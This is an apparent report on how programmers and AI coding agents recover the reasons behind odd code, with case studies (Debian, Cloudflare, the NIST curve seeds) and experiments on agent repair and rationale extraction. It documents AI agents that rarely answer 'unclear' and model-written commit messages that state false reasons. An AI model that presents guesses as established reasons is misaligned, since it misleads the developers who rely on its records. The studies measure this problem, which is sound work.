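Debian restored line 247 but still left out line 467. The reason for leaving it out also soon became hard to find. Bruno (2013), in *Valgrind patch leftovers*, asked why half of the old patch was still there and apologised for not finding any discussion of it in the archive. Roeckx answered that the question came up from time to time and that nothing was wrong with the patch.

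Another participant in the *Valgrind patch leftovers* discussion was less sure. A test program kept starting copies of itself until the operating system reused a process number. On Debian, the two copies with the same number produced the same "random" bytes, but on two other versions of Linux they did not. Roeckx replied that any program that copies itself this way should add fresh data to the generator first. That may well be right, but if the patch caused the difference, the leftover memory had been protecting programs that omitted this step. Line 467 would then have had a use that its author never intended, so no commit message could have mentioned it.

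### Cloudflare's missing processor limit

Cloudflare handles web traffic for a large number of sites and filters out attacks with a web application firewall. On 2 July 2019, an engineer added a firewall rule that used up the processing capacity of Cloudflare's machines around the world, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages for 27 minutes. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, a postmortem by the company's chief technology officer (Graham-Cumming, 2019), lists eleven things that went wrong. The second is that somebody had mistakenly removed a protection against excessive processor use during a refactoring a few weeks earlier.

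The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for. When part of the pattern fails to match, the software goes back and tries another way of dividing up the text. Graham-Cumming shows that a simplified version of the pattern needs 23 steps to match `x=x`, but 555 steps when there are 20 x's after the equals sign. With longer text and a more complicated pattern, the number can become very large. Cloudflare's matching software had no limit of its own, so the firewall depended on the protection that was no longer there.

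The refactoring was meant to make the firewall use less processor time. An engineer with that aim could easily have seen code that monitors the processor as wasteful, but Graham-Cumming does not explain how the mistake happened. "By mistake" could mean that the engineer deleted the protection on purpose without understanding it, or that it disappeared unnoticed when the surrounding code changed. Reading the history could have helped in the first case, but in the second nobody would have known to look, and only a careful comparison of the old and new behaviour would have helped.

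The postmortem also does not state whether the original reason for the protection was on record, or whether anybody looked for it. The case is therefore good evidence of what can happen after a safeguard disappears, but not evidence of a failed search for the reason behind it.

The firewall ran without the protection for some time before anything went wrong, which is the most useful detail for a cautious programmer. Cloudflare had handled 476 requests to change its firewall rules in the previous 60 days, or about eight a day. At that rate, more than a hundred would have gone through in any two weeks without the protection. An engineer who checked on the refactoring after two weeks would have found a faster firewall and no complaints.

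Cloudflare's tests did not catch the problem either. They sent a huge number of web requests through the firewall to check that it blocked the right ones, but did not measure processor use. Even with the rule that caused the outage in place, the tests took no longer than before. They would therefore have passed with or without the protection, as would the test in the OkHttp example on a recent phone.

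Cloudflare normally releases software in stages, first to its own employees, then to a few customers, and then to everyone. Changes to firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. The refactoring was a software change and presumably went through the stages, but a gradual release reveals only the harm a change causes at the time, and the refactoring removed the protection before the rule that would need it existed.

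Graham-Cumming warns that a single root cause, "while satisfying, may obscure the reality". An entry in a research database, also called *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, quotes a similar remark at the top but lists the regular expression in its root cause field. That choice is fair if the entry must give one cause, but anyone searching that field for outages that began with a deleted safeguard would miss one of the clearest examples.

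Cloudflare restored the protection within days, and the postmortem now records why it is needed. An engineer who later questions the protection's overhead can read about the outage, but would have to know where to look, because the postmortem does not identify the commit that removed the protection or the one that restored it.

They would also have to check whether the reason still applies. The same list of repairs includes a plan to switch, by 31 July 2019, to matching software with a guaranteed limit on its running time. That switch might make the restored protection unnecessary. The company also planned to replace the old firewall. They could find out which of these plans it carried out only by checking the current code.

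### The seeds that nobody could explain

The elliptic-curve seeds remained a mystery for a quarter of a century, even though nothing had been deleted and only a few numbers were involved. Computers use elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects, to encrypt data and to sign it so that others can check who sent it. In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of curves, and much of the web came to rely on them. Each curve came with a 20-byte number called a seed. To obtain the curve, a program scrambles the seed with a hash function and derives some of the curve's parameters from the result.

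This procedure lets anyone confirm that a curve came from its seed, but it doesn't show where the seed came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. If the agency had secretly known of a weakness in certain curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

Specialists mostly considered this unlikely. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that academic researchers would not have missed such a large class of weak curves for so long. But the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later described how someone with enough freedom to choose the seed might have exploited a hypothetical weakness. Nobody could rule this out because there was no record of how the agency had chosen the seeds.

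Jerry Solinas, who had worked at the NSA, recalled producing the NIST elliptic curve seeds by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably with a counter. Bob Reiter, who wrote the program, did not remember the details, and they could not find any archives. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* gives a second-hand version with the phrase "Jerry deserves a raise" and adds that the computer had since been replaced or upgraded. Solinas tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none produced the seeds.

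These failures were weak evidence against the story. The original sentence might have ended with a full stop or a new line, and the counter could have taken several forms, so even somebody who remembered the joke perfectly might have needed many attempts. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the missing phrases, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. In the announcement, he asked password crackers to guess sentences, but warned that human memory is fallible and that parts of the story might be wrong.

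The story was wrong about the method. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, to find out how the numbers had been produced, without any hints. Claude set the joke aside and tested whether the program had used one of the ordinary random number generators of the 1990s. It compared the seeds with the output of 34 combinations of generators. In several seeds, the top bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, which is typical of one family of generators and had a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening by accident.

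Anyone who knows such a generator's internal state can predict its output, because each number follows from the one before. In less than half an hour, Claude reconstructed that state from the seeds, ran the generator backwards and recovered ten starting values, each of which was a time from the computer's clock. All ten times fell between May 1997 and April 1998, when the work would have been going on.

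Valsorda (2026) checked the result independently. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* describes a program that sets the generator to one of those times, takes 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed, and rejects any that don't give a valid curve. When it starts from 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd attempt is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Since a seed has 160 bits, an exact match could hardly be a coincidence.

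According to Valsorda's list, the program finds 21 acceptable seeds in the search that produces the ten published ones. Nobody knows why the NSA passed over the other 11, though a bug in the original program is one possibility. Infobae adds that the origin of one more seed, for a different type of curve, is also unexplained, as are the starting points that the standard specifies on four of the main curves.

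The skipped seeds hardly matter to the question of a backdoor. Valsorda calculated that the agency would have had barely 30 bits of choice even if it could have picked any moment in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. The method that Bernstein and Lange described needed 70 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of options. Someone investigating a strange structure may likewise be able to stop before the history is complete, once all the remaining possibilities are harmless.

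The practical consequences were small, because most experts already trusted the curves and nobody had to change anything. But the missing record had damaged the curves' reputation. Valsorda believes that years of speculation reduced confidence in sound systems, and would now recommend the NIST curves over a popular rival that Bernstein designed. The prize went to the charity behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. Robinson (2026) wrote for the charity in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that people had grown sceptical because nobody could remember how the engineers had made the seeds.

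This history also shows the limits of asking the author. Solinas gave an account in 2015, some 18 years after the event. The year was about right, and the counter was close to the truth, since the program did work through thousands of candidates in order. But the account led other people to search for a sentence that had never existed. An old recollection is useful as a hypothesis to test, and an agent that copies one into a comment should include the person's name and the date of the recollection, so that later readers don't mistake it for a record made at the time.

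Claude could solve the puzzle without any records because the seeds still carried traces of the program that produced them, and because a correct answer would reproduce them exactly. The reasons for ordinary code can seldom be recovered this way. A programmer can learn precisely what a guard clause does by running it, but not what outage or complaint led somebody to write it.

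## AI agents as readers and writers of history

An AI agent, like a person, has to read the records to find out why someone wrote a line of code. In early tests, agents fixed somewhat more bugs when they could see the history of the faulty code, but some of the better models gained little or nothing. Software that extracts the recorded reason for a change seldom misses it, but also returns many unrelated sentences. Agents now also write much of the history, and some of the reasons they record are guesses.

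### Repairing patches with and without a history

Coding agents often return one large patch that serves several purposes. Jiang, Kim and colleagues built RucTangle, which splits such a patch into a series of commits, and then tested whether this history helped other agents repair the code (*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, 2026).

RucTangle asks a language model to group the changes by purpose, put the groups in order and write a message for each. It then applies the commits one at a time and checks that the project's tests still load after each. A careless split can easily fail this check. If one commit replaces `local` with `sqlite` in a program's list of storage systems and another makes the same replacement in the default setting, the program cannot start between them, whichever comes first. When a check fails, RucTangle first tries reordering the commits, then asks the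 model for a new plan, and finally merges neighbouring commits. In one evaluation, all 131 histories it produced passed the check, whereas 21% to 37% of those from four other methods had at least one version that did not load.

When every commit leaves a working version, Git's bisect command can find the commit that broke a test. It runs the test on a version halfway through the history, then repeats this on the half that must contain the fault until one commit is left, so searching eight commits takes about three rounds.

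For the repair experiment, Jiang and colleagues collected 453 patches in which one of six agents had broken tests that used to pass. The median patch changed seven files and added 265 lines. Two other models, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Nemotron, tried to repair each patch three times with the history and three times without it. A repair succeeded only if it fixed all the broken tests and broke no others. Four more models tried to repair a sample of 150 patches, once with the history and once without it.

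| Model | Patches | Successful attempts, without and with history | Attempts that fixed all the broken tests, without and with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 453 | 26.9%, 31.3% | 32.8%, 39.7% |
| Nemotron | 453 | 30.8%, 36.0% | 41.2%, 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 150 | 29.3%, 36.0% | 35.3%, 41.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 150 | 50.0%, 53.3% | 62.7%, 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 150 | 61.3%, 61.3% | 72.0%, 79.3% |
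| GPT-6-Luna | 150 | 50.0%, 48.7% | 70.7%, 79.3% |

The results for the last four models are less certain. Qwen3.7-Flash made five more repairs and GPT-6-Luna made two fewer, and either difference could be due to chance.

All six models fixed the original failures more often with the history, but five of them also broke other tests more often. GPT-6-Luna fixed all the original failures in 119 attempts with the history and 106 without, but 46 of the 119 broke other tests, compared with 31 of the 106. Agents with the history were also more likely to change the code at all, which gave them more chances to break something. This explains little of GPT-6-Luna's result, since it left changes in 147 attempts with the history and 144 without. Perhaps an agent that knows which commit caused the failure tends to undo too much of that commit.

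The experiment does not isolate the effect of the commit messages. The agents received the history together with the result of the bisect search, which identified the probable culprit. Two rival tools, Armchr and Atomizer, supplied histories without a bisect result. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 28.8% of attempts with either tool, and Nemotron succeeded in 31.3% with Armchr and 32.3% with Atomizer. The gains with these tools were less than half as large as those with RucTangle, which suggests that the bisect result produced much of RucTangle's gain, although the rival histories may also have been worse. Every history also included diffs, and no group of agents received the diffs without the messages.

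In a further test, the researchers randomly merged neighbouring commits until each history had half as many. Nemotron's success rate on the 150 patches fell from 34.9% to 31.8%, and the share of attempts that broke other tests rose from 25.6% to 28.4%. A history of smaller commits may therefore help an agent preserve what already works. But merging also made the suspect commit larger and combined its message with its neighbours' messages, so the cause is again unclear.

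### A message that helped and a message that misled

Two of the repairs show what a commit message can do. In pydantic-xml, a Python library that handles XML documents, an agent had added a call to `consume()`, which marks part of a document as processed so that the parser doesn't report it later as unexpected input. `consume()` also empties that part, and the agent had put the call before the code that reads the contents, so a test failed.

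Someone who saw only the failed test could easily conclude that the call was the mistake. In one attempt without the history, Qwen3-Coder-Next deleted it. The test then passed, but three others failed because the parser was reporting processed elements as unexpected. In an attempt with the history, the same model read in the commit message that processed elements should no longer count as unhandled input. It kept the call but moved it below the code that reads the contents, which fixed the test without breaking anything.

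The message contained a Need, and the agent used it much as Chesterton's principle recommends. But this is only one pair of attempts. In the attempt without the history, the model also recognised the call's purpose, from the code's documentation, but deleted the call anyway, so knowing a reason evidently does not ensure that an agent will act on it.

The other repair concerned poethepoet, a command-line program. An agent had deleted the code that adds line breaks at the end of the help text, and eight tests failed. The commit message in RucTangle's history called the line breaks "redundant" because "callers already handle line breaks", which was false. In one attempt, Qwen3-Coder-Next found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but each time it went back to the message and raised the possibility that the tests were wrong instead. It reached the 80-step limit without changing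 anything. In another attempt it expressed similar doubts but restored the code, and all eight tests passed.

Nemotron repaired the same patch in all three attempts with the history and in none without it. In one successful attempt, it suspected a call that trims text but left it alone after finding the call in a version of the file from before the patch. A history with a false commit message was still more useful than no history, because its diffs were accurate.

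A model that had not made the changes wrote both messages, inferring the purpose of the changes from the patch and the project's code. The helpful explanation of `consume()` was a correct guess, but a reader couldn't tell from the wording that it was right and the guess about line breaks was wrong. An agent could have checked the guess about line breaks by looking at the callers or running the program. Claims about how code behaves can usually be tested this way, unlike claims about a customer's complaint or an old outage.

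### How much a project's own history helps

Unlike RucTangle, which wrote its histories for the experiment, *HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the history that projects already had. It tested its agent on 854 bugs from Java projects and 501 from Python projects. Before each repair, the software ran blame on the faulty lines to find a commit, then gave the agent either a list of function names from the files that the commit had changed, the affected function before and after the commit, or the diff. If the bug was missing code, and so had no faulty line to trace, the software used the nearest line of code above the gap.

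The agent did not receive commit messages, so the experiment tested the value of old code, not of stated reasons. For each model, the table shows how many bugs the agent repaired without history and with whichever of the three kinds of history worked best for that model.

| Model | Exact faulty lines: Java (854 bugs) | Exact faulty lines: Python (501) | Estimated lines: Java (827) | Estimated lines: Python (361) |
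|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 522, 545 | 373, 377 | 466, 483 | 209, 230 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 218, 330 | 160, 217 | 281, 306 | 150, 160 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 129, 212 | 91, 120 | 87, 145 | 54, 51 |

When the agent was given the exact faulty lines, history raised the number of repairs by 4.4% and 1.1% for DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, but neither gain was statistically significant. The two weaker models made between 32% and 64% more repairs with history. Shi and colleagues think a strong model can repair more bugs from the current code alone, while a weaker one needs history to fill gaps in its understanding.

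The exact lines came from the developers' own fixes, which nobody has before a bug is fixed. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with standard tools that estimate where a fault is from the tests that run each line. The tools ranked a line that the developers had changed among the ten most suspicious for only about 30% of the bugs. Blame on the wrong line leads to an unrelated commit, and most of the benefit disappeared. Only Qwen3-Coder-Next on the Java bugs still had a significant gain. An agent investigating why a particular line exists is in a better position because it already knows which line to trace.

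HAFixAgent's most impressive results can be explained by factors other than history. It repaired 56.6% more Java bugs than RepairAgent, an earlier system, using the same DeepSeek model. But it repaired 50% more even without history, so nearly all of that lead came from the agent's design. Shi and colleagues also report that at least one of the three kinds of history led to a repair for 684 of the Java bugs, compared with 522 without history. But the agent had three attempts at each bug with history and only one without, and extra attempts can help even when no history is provided. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-Coder-Next without history repaired 26.9% of patches per attempt, but 40.4% at least once in three attempts.

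Shi and colleagues attribute the extra repairs to the history because they set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Jiang and colleagues used the same setting and still got different results from repeated attempts. A fairer test would also allow three attempts without history.

In a few cases, the old code contained the fix. One bug in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, arose because the function `corr()` no longer set an option that it had once set by default. The agent saw the earlier version and restored the default. More often, the history only helped the agent find the right function, and the agent wrote its own fix.

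Older commits can help an agent find the code to fix even if they never touched the faulty line. In *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025), Wang, Xu and colleagues let an agent search the messages of up to 7,000 earlier commits and open their diffs and linked tickets. It could also read summaries of the 200 files that developers had edited most often. The agent had to name the files that needed changing to fix a bug. On 500 bugs, its first five guesses included all the right files 76.5% of the time, up from 71.6% without the commits and summaries. On a newer set of 130 bugs, the figure rose from 63.1% to 66.2%, a gain of about four bugs.

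The commit messages were more useful than the summaries. On the larger set, the agent reached 74.3% with the searchable commits alone and 72.8% with the summaries alone. But in projects with fewer than 10,000 commits, the full memory reduced accuracy from 67.4% to 54.3%, or six fewer bugs out of 46. The largest gain was in pytest, which had the shortest history of the seven projects listed separately, so the results only loosely support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a rich history makes the memory useful. They also used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the agent needed the messages only to find related changes, regardless of any reasons the messages gave.

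### Extracting the recorded reason

Argus, the tool that Sun and colleagues built on their hand-labelled records, extracts the reasons for a commit. It first collects the commit message, tickets, pull requests and other records linked to the commit. A language model, o4-mini, then reads them with the diff and labels each sentence that expresses a Goal, a Need or an Alternative. The model does this three times, and Argus keeps the labels that appear in at least two runs. Finally, the model writes a short summary for each type of label.

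Sun and colleagues tuned the instructions on a few commits and tested Argus on 50 others. Overall, 51.4% of the labels Argus gave were correct (its precision), and it found 93.2% of the labels that the researchers had given (its recall).

| Part of the reason | Labels from Argus | Correct labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 137 | 105 | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Need | 130 | 51 | 39.2% | 91.1% |
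| Alternatives | 52 | 8 | 15.4% | 80.0% |
| All three | 319 | 164 | 51.4% | 93.2% |

Argus's overall precision overstates how reliable it is for an agent checking what would go wrong if it deleted something. The agent would rely on the sentences labeled Need, and three out of five of those are mislabeled. Many of them look like reasons for the change because they describe a real problem, but the commit didn't address that problem. In one case, Argus picked out a complaint that a program's debug mode was not logging certain events, although the commit only tidied the code and removed an unnecessary package.

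Argus also misread part of ticket 666, which concerned the ALPN crashes in OkHttp. Argus labelled a workaround suggested in one comment as an Alternative, but the reply explained that the app already contained that workaround, so it was not another possible solution.

Mistakes of this kind carry over into the summaries. The researchers graded a Need for 33 of the 50 test commits. For nine of these, the records contained no Need, and Argus had assembled one from irrelevant sentences. This implies that 26 of the 50 commits had no recorded Need and that Argus supplied a false one for about a third of them.

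An agent that trusts the summary might keep useless code because of an unrelated problem. More dangerously, it might find that somebody fixed the supposed problem years ago and delete code that is still needed for another reason. A false Need can therefore be worse than none, because an agent that knows it has no explanation may be careful.

An empty result from Argus is more trustworthy than a positive one. Argus missed only five of the 56 sentences that expressed a Need, so an empty result is fairly good evidence that the collected records don't contain one. It also marked only 12 of the 390 test sentences that came from irrelevant records. Most of its mistakes came from records about the right commit. A sensible agent would use Argus to choose which sentences to read, then open the original discussion around each one.

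A stronger model does not necessarily solve the problem. With the same instructions, precision fell to 42.3% for GPT-5.2 and 29.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because these models read reasons into background remarks. Rewriting the instructions for each model raised precision to 52.4% and 32.9%, respectively.

Twelve Java programmers also rated Argus's summaries for 18 of the commits. In 29 of 35 ratings (83%), they agreed that the summary helped them understand the reason for a change, and in 30 (86%) that it could save effort. But they saw only the commit message, the diff and the summary, so they usually couldn't tell whether a plausible Need was the real one. The study did not measure whether they understood the change correctly or worked faster. Three programmers asked for links to the sources, which would let a reader catch many false Needs.

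### Agents that rarely answer "unclear"

In *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) tested whether agents could match the categories people had assigned to commits, review comments and lines of code. The agents could explore the whole repository, while ordinary language models received a fixed selection of material. One task was to decide whether each of 129 commits fixed a fault, adapted the software to something new or improved existing code. Agents were right 89% to 90% of the time. Models that saw only the commit message were right 88% to 94% of the time, so access to the repository did not measurably improve accuracy.

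These categories are much broader than a Need. Another of Härtel's tasks comes closer to explaining a particular line. Agents had to decide whether each of 212 lines from bug-fixing commits helped to fix the bug or did something else. They agreed with the human labels that Herbold and colleagues had collected on only 50% to 56% of the lines, or roughly 62% to 70% after excluding 42 lines on which people had not reached a consensus. Some of the remaining disagreement came from lines that fit more than one category, such as those in a test written to check the fix.

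The instructions allowed the answer "unclear", but agents hardly ever used it. The human label was "unclear" for those 42 lines and for 44 review comments, and each of the three agent set-ups chose a definite category for at least 85 of these 86 items. This was not always overconfidence, because the people who labelled the comments hadn't seen the surrounding discussion, and Härtel later found that some of their labels needed changing. But "unclear" is often the right answer to a question about purpose, because the records contain no Need for roughly 35% to 60% of changes. An agent that always gives an explanation will be wrong in many of those cases, and readers won't be able to tell which from its answers.

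### Reasons written by agents

Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, according to Jiang and colleagues. Searches for why code exists will therefore increasingly lead to a change that an agent made, and often to a message that it wrote.

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, argues that such a message typically only summarizes the diff. If so, it can supply a Goal but not a reason that was never visible in the code. This is plausible, but Stetsenko gives no figures. Jiang and colleagues' false explanation of the line breaks shows that a model can misdescribe a change, but they did not measure the accuracy of their messages. Neither paper estimates how often agents' messages and pull requests state a reason.

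People's messages can be wrong too. One commit in Härtel's study had a message describing a fix to a check on a list's length, but the diff only replaced the check with an equivalent one and changed some logging. The person labelling the commit classed it as a bug fix, as the message suggested, while agents that read the diff recognised it as a clean-up.

The information available to the writer probably matters more than whether the writer is a person or a machine. An agent that has just finished a task still has the original request, the failed tests and the approaches it rejected, so it could record a real Need. A program that writes the message later from the diff has to infer one, as RucTangle did. *DevTales*, by Allen, Park and Kelleher, gave a model more material, including the programmer's web searches, successive versions of the code and short labels that people had written for each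 step, and the model turned this into a story of how the code developed. In a study with seven student programmers, the stories helped with questions about why the code was the way it was.

An inferred reason can also spread from one record to another. If a model writes a commit message from the diff and then writes the pull request description from that message, the two will match, but the second is not independent evidence for the first. A later agent may copy the same claim into a code comment. Anyone who finds the same explanation in several places should therefore check whether any of them contains information that could not have come from the diff, such as an error report or a link to a failing build.

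An accurate commit message can still be attached to the wrong lines if an agent groups changes incorrectly. For *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) combined real commits from ten Python projects into 800 large patches and asked agents to split them again. The agents saw the code before the change and the combined diff, but no history. The researchers scored the results against the developers' own commits, on a scale where random grouping scores about 0 and identical grouping scores 1. Four combinations of model and software scored between 0.29 and 0.46.

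A low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad history, because developers can reasonably divide the same work in several ways. But some of the errors would mislead someone searching the history. Agents tended to group changes from the same file even when they served different purposes. In 35% of the patches, at least one file contained changes from more than one of the original commits. An agent that grouped these changes could explain an odd check with the reason for a neighbouring change. Lin and colleagues did not grade the commit messages, so their scores cover only the grouping.

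### What a passing test leaves out

Three of these studies measured whether an agent repaired a bug or found the right files. Others scored how well a model labelled sentences, sorted commits or grouped changes. AgentSZZ only had to find the commit that introduced a fault. No agent in these studies had to decide whether to delete strange but working code, and only Argus had to recover a stated Need.

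Success at repair may not carry over to that decision. In a repair task, the agent starts with a failing test and can check its fix by seeing whether the test passes. An agent that is tidying code has no such signal, and the tests may pass even if it removes something important, as they would have with OkHttp's version check. Jiang and colleagues counted the tests that a repair broke, which is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring harm from a careless change, but this count misses harm to any structure that the tests don't cover.

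A repair can also pass the tests and still be wrong. Shi and colleagues compared 144 patches that passed all the tests with the developers' own fixes and judged only 60% of the patches correct. For the Python bugs, 57% of the sampled patches made with history were correct, compared with 22% of those made without it. For the Java bugs there was almost no difference (70% and 72%). The samples without history contained only 18 patches each, so the Python result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

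The histories in these tests also differed from those someone investigating old code would have to read. RucTangle's history covered a single recent patch, and HAFixAgent used only one earlier commit per bug. Neither required an agent to follow a line of code through several moves, find an old ticket and work out whether the reason recorded in it still applied.

Stetsenko proposes an experiment that would come closer. Two teams would work on the same project for six months, and only one would record constraints and rejected solutions in its commit messages. Among other things, the researchers would count how often agents proposed a solution the team had already rejected. Stetsenko has not reported any results, and the count would not include cases where an agent removed needed code.

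A direct test would give agents odd code structures that the researchers already knew to be needed or useless. The records would contain a true reason for each structure, a false one or none. The test would have to include useless structures, because otherwise an agent that never deleted anything would get a perfect score.

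## How often odd or apparently useless code is needed

When an agent can't find the reason for a strange piece of code, whether it should delete the code depends partly on how often such code is needed. No study seems to have measured this directly, but researchers have measured how often unusual code is a mistake, and large companies have described how they delete unused code. This evidence suggests that code is still needed less than about 5% of the time if nothing references it and usage logs show no use. For odd code that still runs, the figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%.

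### Slips and special cases

Odd code can be a sign of error because programmers on a project solve the same problem in the same way hundreds of times. Code that differs may be a mistake, with no reason behind it.

The opposite argument is that the obvious version of a piece of code is usually the easiest to write, so a programmer who wrote something longer had probably tried the obvious version or knew that it would fail. OkHttp's lookup of an unused class, for example, is unlikely to be an accident.

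These arguments apply to different kinds of odd code. A slip usually leaves something out or uses the wrong name, whereas an extra check or a special case is more likely to be deliberate. But a programmer can also paste in an extra check without thinking about it. Appearance can also mislead, as with Debian's two identical lines, only one of which was vital.

### Code that breaks a program's own habits

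In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for bugs in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems without first knowing what rules the code had to follow. Their tools inferred the rules from the code in two ways.

One method was to look for contradictions in the code. For example, a function in a Linux driver reads data through `tty`, a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address). Three lines later, it tests whether `tty` is null (points to nothing). Reading through a null pointer can crash the system, so either the test is pointless or the earlier read is unsafe. A tool can report the contradiction without determining which is true. Somebody had copied the driver code into twenty places.

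The other way was statistical. If a program nearly always checks whether a certain function has failed, a call without that check is suspicious. The tool counts all the uses (n) and those that follow the supposed rule (e), then ranks the exceptions by this score:

z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

The score is high when there are many uses and well over 90% of them follow the rule. One exception among 1,000 uses gives a score of 10.4, but one among 20 gives only 0.7, and one among five gives a negative score. An agent that finds one function differing from four similar ones therefore has very little evidence of a mistake.

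| What the tool reported | Errors | False alarms | Share that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pointer used first and tested for null afterwards | 102 | 4 | 96% |
| A result used without the usual check for failure | 195 | 37 | 84% |
| A pointer found to be null and then used anyway | 79 | 26 | 75% |
| Memory used after the program had released it | 23 | 11 | 68% |
| A pointer tested when its value was already known | 24 | 10 | 71% |

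These shares are higher than they would be for all unusual code, because Engler and colleagues read the most suspicious reports first and stopped when false alarms became too common. They also acknowledged that, as outsiders, they could mistake correct code for a bug if they missed the reason for it. To guard against this, they sent nearly all the bugs to the systems' main developers, who fixed many immediately.

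Only the last row is mainly about code that looks unnecessary, and even there, removing the check was not always the right way to fix an error. One graphics driver mapped two areas of the card's memory in turn, and after mapping each one it tested whether the first area was available. The second test looked redundant, but the programmer had meant to test the second area. Deleting that test would not have changed the driver's behaviour, but it would have removed the best clue that the second area was never checked.

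Other superfluous checks had once been needed. Code in a commercial system checked in four places whether a function called `GetFrame` had failed, although the function could no longer fail. An early version could, and programmers kept copying the old checks after it changed. Finding the same odd check in several places is therefore weak evidence that anybody still needs it.

### When the odd code is right

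Engler and colleagues also found correct code that looked unusual, in a case where the normal-looking version was dangerous. When the Linux function `seg_alloc` failed, it returned an error number encoded as a memory address instead of the usual null pointer, so callers had to detect failure with a special test, `IS_ERR`. The tool flagged a caller that used `IS_ERR` because the usual null check seemed to be missing.

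That caller was right, but another used the usual null test, which could not detect the failure, so the kernel would have written to a meaningless address and corrupted its memory. The researchers, who had examined more than a thousand errors by hand, ranked this error among the worst. An agent that changed the odd caller to match the common style would have introduced the same bug there.

They then checked 295 calls for consistent use of `IS_ERR` and found five errors and six false alarms. All six false alarms came from unusual coding styles, whereas nearly all those in the null-pointer tests came from macros, abbreviations that expand into longer code before the program is compiled. A false alarm can therefore result from a tool's limitations as well as from a programmer's deliberate exception, and the overall false-alarm rate does not separate the two.

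Tools that check how programs use software libraries learn common patterns of use from examples and report code that departs from them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (2017) found that such tools had low precision and missed most misuses, and traced the false alarms to seven causes. A single project did not seem to contain enough examples for the tools to learn correct use. An agent that compares an odd line only with the rest of the project may likewise mistake a rare but correct use for an error.

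### Lines that a language model finds improbable

Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues measured oddity more generally in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015). They took 8,296 bug-fixing commits from ten Java projects and treated the lines that each fix removed or replaced as buggy. A simple language model, trained on other files in the same project, then estimated how probable each word or symbol was in its context. Lines with less probable contents received higher scores, measured in bits, where each additional bit means half the probability.

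When a fix removed only one or two lines from a file, those lines had scored 1.67 to 1.80 bits higher on average than lines without a known bug, so the model gave their words and symbols about a third of the usual probability. In Netty, a networking library, one programmer called `setSuccess` where the same file used `trySuccess` three times. Correcting the name reduced the line's score from 5.96 to 1.34.

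The average difference was only 0.80 to 0.84 bits when the sample included fixes that removed up to 30 lines. Ray and colleagues suggest that larger fixes also change ordinary lines that are only indirectly related to the bug. This fits Herbold and colleagues' finding that many lines in a bug fix do something other than fix the bug.

The method misses some bugs and flags some correct code. In one case, a programmer copied a line and forgot to change the variable name, and the buggy line scored low because the project already contained the same text. A correct line that wrote to a log scored high only because nothing like it had appeared before.

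A high score is also much weaker evidence of a bug than it appears from the averages, because known bugs are rare. The data contained 88,058 buggy lines and about 58.4 million unchanged ones, or one buggy line for every 663 unchanged lines. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, separated by the largest difference the researchers found, a line two standard deviations above the average would have only about a 0.4% chance of being buggy, roughly 2.6 times that of a typical line.

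This calculation counts only bugs that developers fixed within roughly three months, so the true figure is higher, though probably still far below the 71% to 96% in most of Engler and colleagues' table. Their tools looked for specific contradictions and departures from usual coding patterns, whereas a language model gives a high score to anything rare. Ray and colleagues got better results when they compared each line only with others of its type, such as `if` statements, and allowed for how often that type had contained bugs. These adjustments made reading the highest-scoring 5% of lines first more than twice as efficient as reading lines at random, up from only 17% more efficient.

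An agent should therefore not assume that a line is a mistake just because it looks strange. But these figures do not show that most strange lines are needed, because a line can be free of bugs and still be useless.

### How three companies delete unused code

Deleting code is routine at Meta, where 7.26% of code changes have a title or tag containing "remove", "delete" or "unneeded", according to *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025). Only 0.52% contain "dead", and fewer than one in 10,000 use the phrases programmers typically use to admit that a solution is makeshift. A search for such admissions will therefore find very few of a project's temporary hacks.

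Google's system, Sensenmann, starts with a map of which programs, libraries and tests depend on which others (Norman, 2023). A library that no program includes is a candidate for deletion. To find unused programs, Google records each time one runs in its data centres or on employees' computers. If a program has not run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it, along with any libraries that only it uses.

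Sensenmann does not count a test run as use, because automatic tests would then prevent any tested library from being deleted. It tries to match each test to the library it checks so that it can delete an unused library and its tests together. A test that runs an odd line of code is also weak evidence that anyone needs that line, unless the test records what would go wrong without it.

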